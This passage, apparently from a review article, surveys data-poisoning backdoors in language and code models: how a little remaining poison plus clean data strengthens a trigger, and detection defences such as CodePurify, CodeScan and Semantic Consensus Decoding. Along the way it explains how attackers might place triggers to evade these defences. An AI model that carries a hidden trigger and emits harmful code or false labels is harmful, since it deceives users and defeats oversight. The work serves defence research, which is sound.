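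Very low poisoning rates are also likely to make the trigger harder to find, because its total depends on how many samples contain it. The lowest rate tested, 1%, would be about 4,500 poisoned samples in a dataset of 454,451. With only 20 poisoned samples, the total would be more than 200 times smaller, and unusual but harmless tokens could easily outrank the trigger.

### What the remaining poison can do

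*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can make a fixed amount of poison more powerful. If a filter removes most of the poison, the clean data may therefore not drown out the rest.

In the main experiment, researchers told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from unrelated data written by another copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists. This copy never answered in German, even when a prompt contained the name.

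Then they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

A test with images is closer to the case of a defect detector poisoned with false labels. The researchers added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They trained a small classifier on these and on correctly labelled pictures of other digits, then tested it on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch. It classified 9.8% of them as 7s. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, it classified 60.5% as 7s.

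The likely reason is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned samples, so the model can link the behaviour to either one. Clean samples of the same task rule out the task, which leaves the trigger. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. If there are nₚ poisoned and n_c clean samples, the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)).

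The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, and q, from 0 to 1, is how closely the clean samples resemble the poisoned ones. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the formula gives:

| Poisoned samples | Clean samples | Strength of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
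| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.03 |

A filter that removed 90% of the 5,000 poisoned samples would still leave 500 of them and a third of the effect. This is consistent with the experiments, in which Qwen3-8B began to learn the German backdoor from about 500 poisoned samples among 100,000 clean ones.

Removing poison from a mostly clean dataset still helps, since fewer poisoned samples mean a weaker backdoor. But testing a batch of data by itself is risky. A collector could train a trial model on a suspicious batch, find nothing wrong, add the batch to a large clean collection and end up with a backdoor.

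Replacing most of a fully poisoned batch with clean versions might even make the attack work. In another test with 30,000 lists in total, the model never answered in German when all of them were poisoned, but did so 58.7% of the time when 30% were.

Clarke and colleagues used small models and did not test code backdoors or filters. But most code datasets already contain the contrast that strengthened their backdoors. A defect detector's training set, for example, contains thousands of honestly labelled functions without the trigger. The trigger-free counterparts in the *Kerkoporta* attack provide the same contrast.

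### Screening the finished model

People who download a model, or use one over the internet, usually have no training data to filter. They can still check the model's inputs and outputs.

*CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) checks each program for a trigger before accepting the model's answer. It hides one name or statement at a time and measures how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. Many parts of a clean program usually affect that confidence, whereas a trigger tends to affect it far more than anything else in the program. The tool replaces the suspected trigger with something harmless and runs the model again. In tests on three tasks, this reduced the attack success rate by at least 40%, 40% and 12% compared with older defences. The method suits a trigger that sits in one place, and might do worse against one made of several patterns spread through a program.

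CodeScan, which Yan and colleagues built to detect cases like their Flask example, looks for the payload and doesn't need the trigger. It builds on BAIT, a scanner for ordinary language models. As a side effect of poisoning, a backdoored model given the first token of its payload often produces the rest, whatever the prompt. BAIT therefore tries every token in a vocabulary after many different prompts and looks for one that always leads to the same text.

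This works badly for code. Harmless code is full of stock phrases, such as a list of the months, so a clean model also repeats itself. A poisoned model can write the same payload with different variable names, which makes the outputs look unrelated. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the right first token, it recovered the payload in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

CodeScan compares the structure of the outputs:

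1. The user picks a type of vulnerability and collects ordinary unfinished programs in which it could occur.
2. The tool adds a candidate token to each program and has the model continue.
3. It turns the continuations into syntax trees, smooths out superficial differences and looks for a structure that keeps recurring.
4. A language model judges whether that structure contains the vulnerability. If it does, CodeScan flags the model as poisoned. Otherwise, it tries the next token.

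Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models of three designs, including one with 34 billion parameters. The tests covered four attacks and three types of vulnerability, with and without triggers. CodeScan was over 97% accurate and ran 5.5 times as fast as the most effective alternative. It works through ordinary queries, so a user doesn't need access to the model's weights.

The user must name the vulnerability in advance. That is reasonable for well-known flaws in web applications, but a scan for one flaw gives no assurance about others, and malicious control logic for a particular factory may not fit any standard type. Step 4 also relies on a language model to review code, and CodeBreaker showed that attackers can disguise code to get past such a review. The tool checks models that complete code, so it wouldn't help with a backdoored defect detector, whose payload is a false label.

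### Ignoring the words that might hold a trigger

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, try to stop a chip-design model from acting on a trigger. Their method relies on a guess that attackers will nearly always put the trigger in parts of the request that don't affect how the circuit should behave, such as a plea for clean code. They argue that changing a functional requirement, such as the number of bits, could make the circuit fail its test bench.

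A small language model first reduces the request to its functional requirements. GPT-4o annotated this model's 9,600 training examples, using 100 that two engineers had annotated by hand. The chip-design model then predicts each next token twice, once from the full request and once from the reduced one. If the two predictions differ a lot, the extra wording in the full request may contain a trigger, so the method gives more weight to the prediction from the reduced request.

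In tests with three 7-billion-parameter models and three attacks, the method cut the average attack success rate from 89% to 2.16% on one benchmark and 1.39% on another. The models' ability to write working circuits stayed about the same or improved. The payload was a hidden register that copied the circuit's input without affecting its output, so the usual check, a test bench that compares outputs, can't detect it.

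All three attacks put the trigger where the researchers expected it, as did the earlier attacks the researchers cite to support their guess. But their designers had no reason to avoid this defence. An attacker who knew about it could use a rare combination of functional requirements as the trigger, though that combination might seldom occur in real requests. STBack's trigger fits the meaning of the request, so it might survive the reduction. The method also can't detect poisoning that works without a trigger, because both predictions would lead to the same harmful code.

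### Whether a trigger can stay secret from every defender

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't make a trigger work like a digital signature if the trigger's rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned data. A digital signature is easy to produce with the secret key and practically impossible to forge without it. If a trigger had the same property, no defender could work out the rule behind it, however good their tools.

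The proof is short. Suppose the attacker trains a model on m samples, with labels that depend on whether each one contains the trigger, and the model learns the backdoor. A defender who has m samples labelled in the same way can run the same training. The resulting model is itself a trigger detector, because the defender can feed it any input and see whether the payload comes out. If a share p of inputs contains the trigger, and the model misses a share ε₁ of those and wrongly fires on a share ε₀ of the rest, the detector's error rate is

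ε₁p + ε₀(1 − p).

A low error rate makes both the attacker's backdoor and the defender's detector reliable. The attacker can't defeat the detector by choosing a rule that is impossible to learn from examples, because the attacker's model couldn't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the secret rule depended on the number in one position. With 10,000 triggered samples, the attacker's models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule combined all 16 positions in a way that is hard to learn, both the models and the reconstructions did no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised much of their training data but couldn't apply the rule to new inputs.

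The two sides were also close on three published attacks on ordinary text:

| Trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

In these tests, the defender has the model's weights and a large set of samples already labelled as triggered or not. Anyone who downloads an open model has its weights, but the labelled samples are much harder to get. A collector who had such labels for the training data could simply delete the poisoned samples. Kaneko suggests getting triggered samples from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, or from an investigation after an attack.

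One experiment took the labels from the backdoored model itself. A tool called Piccolo searched for inputs likely to produce the payload, and the model's response to each input determined its label. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings of text, these labels worked as well as perfect ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many samples, and with ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 samples. Piccolo was also given the exact payload, which a real defender often wouldn't know. CodeScan recovers payloads, so the two tools might work well together, but neither paper tests this.

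None of these experiments used code, but the proof doesn't depend on the type of input, so it should apply to a defect detector that an attacker poisoned with false labels. It holds whether the attacker trains the model or only supplies the data. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or optimise the training inputs against a secret rule. It probably doesn't cover BadCode either, because BadCode's labels are all accurate.
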